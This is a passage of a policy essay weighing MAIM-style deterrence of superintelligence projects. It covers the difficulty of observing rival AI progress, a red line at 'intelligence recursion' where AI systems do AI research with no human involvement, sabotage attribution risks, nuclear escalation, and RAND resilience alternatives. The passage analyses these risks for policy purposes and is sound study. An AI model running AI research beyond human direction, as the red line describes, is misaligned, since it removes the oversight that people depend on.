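Rivals can act on the threat only if they know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can watch chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and is much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less equipment than they expected. Progress may also come in bursts, and many separate laboratories contribute to it. Spying on them could provoke a crisis, because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress would also help the spying country catch up.

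Missing a real bid for dominance and wrongly suspecting another project would both be serious mistakes. Suppose one of 20 large AI projects is a real bid, and an intelligence agency has an 80 percent chance of recognising it and a 10 percent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. Only about three in ten of the agency's suspicions would be correct. If it waited for better evidence, it might miss the real bid.

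The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, objects in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear, that nobody could monitor them, and that states might not believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that victims would find sabotage hard to attribute and that retaliation would be uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspection and dialogue would reduce it. Their red line is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They expect most routes from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for rivals to respond, though one critic thinks days or weeks are possible.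 They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating, and no one has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. An attack that disables a project also stops it whether or not the attacker is identified.

The first reply is fair, since rivals would have reason to fear a hidden project even if nobody had thought of MAIM. The red line is less satisfactory because AI takes over research gradually, whereas crashing a power grid is a single act. Kimball quotes leading technologists who warned in July 2026 that they "could be close to automating AI research", and Rendall and colleagues think the first stages may already be visible in the work of coding agents. From outside, a data centre where people direct the agents looks the same as one where nobody does. An inspector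 with access to the records might tell them apart, but getting that access requires the cooperation that the threat is supposed to produce.

The reply on attribution also leaves out the risk of blaming the wrong state. Sabotage may stop a project without anyone knowing who carried it out, but the victim will still try to find out. A nuclear-armed victim might retaliate against a rival that wasn't responsible, and a third party could exploit this to start a war.

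### What sabotage would do to nuclear stability

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that states may learn to protect their AI projects from cyberattack. The threat to those projects would then rest on missile strikes alone, a situation they call dangerously unstable. A country whose radars detected missiles heading for a data centre would have minutes to decide whether they were nuclear and what else they might hit.

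Hendrycks and Khoja would discourage states from hardening their projects so much that it looks like a drastic escalation, and would treat hardening in defiance of demands for transparency as proof of hostile intent. But a company also needs strong security to keep criminals from stealing its models, and Jervis's spiral begins when a state treats a defensive measure as hostile.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is discouraging because Perry World House judged in November 2026 that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate had not succeeded so far, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

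Two RAND proposals would rely on resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whichever country leads in AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both approaches resemble Wohlstetter's answer to the bomber problem, which was to ensure that a state could absorb the worst attack and still respond.

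The danger to a state that lags in AI depends partly on whether superintelligence could stop it from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the defender's countermeasures. A state that loses the AI race can still deter an attack if its submarines stay hidden and its orders get through. If its leaders believe this, they have less reason to bomb a rival's data centre.
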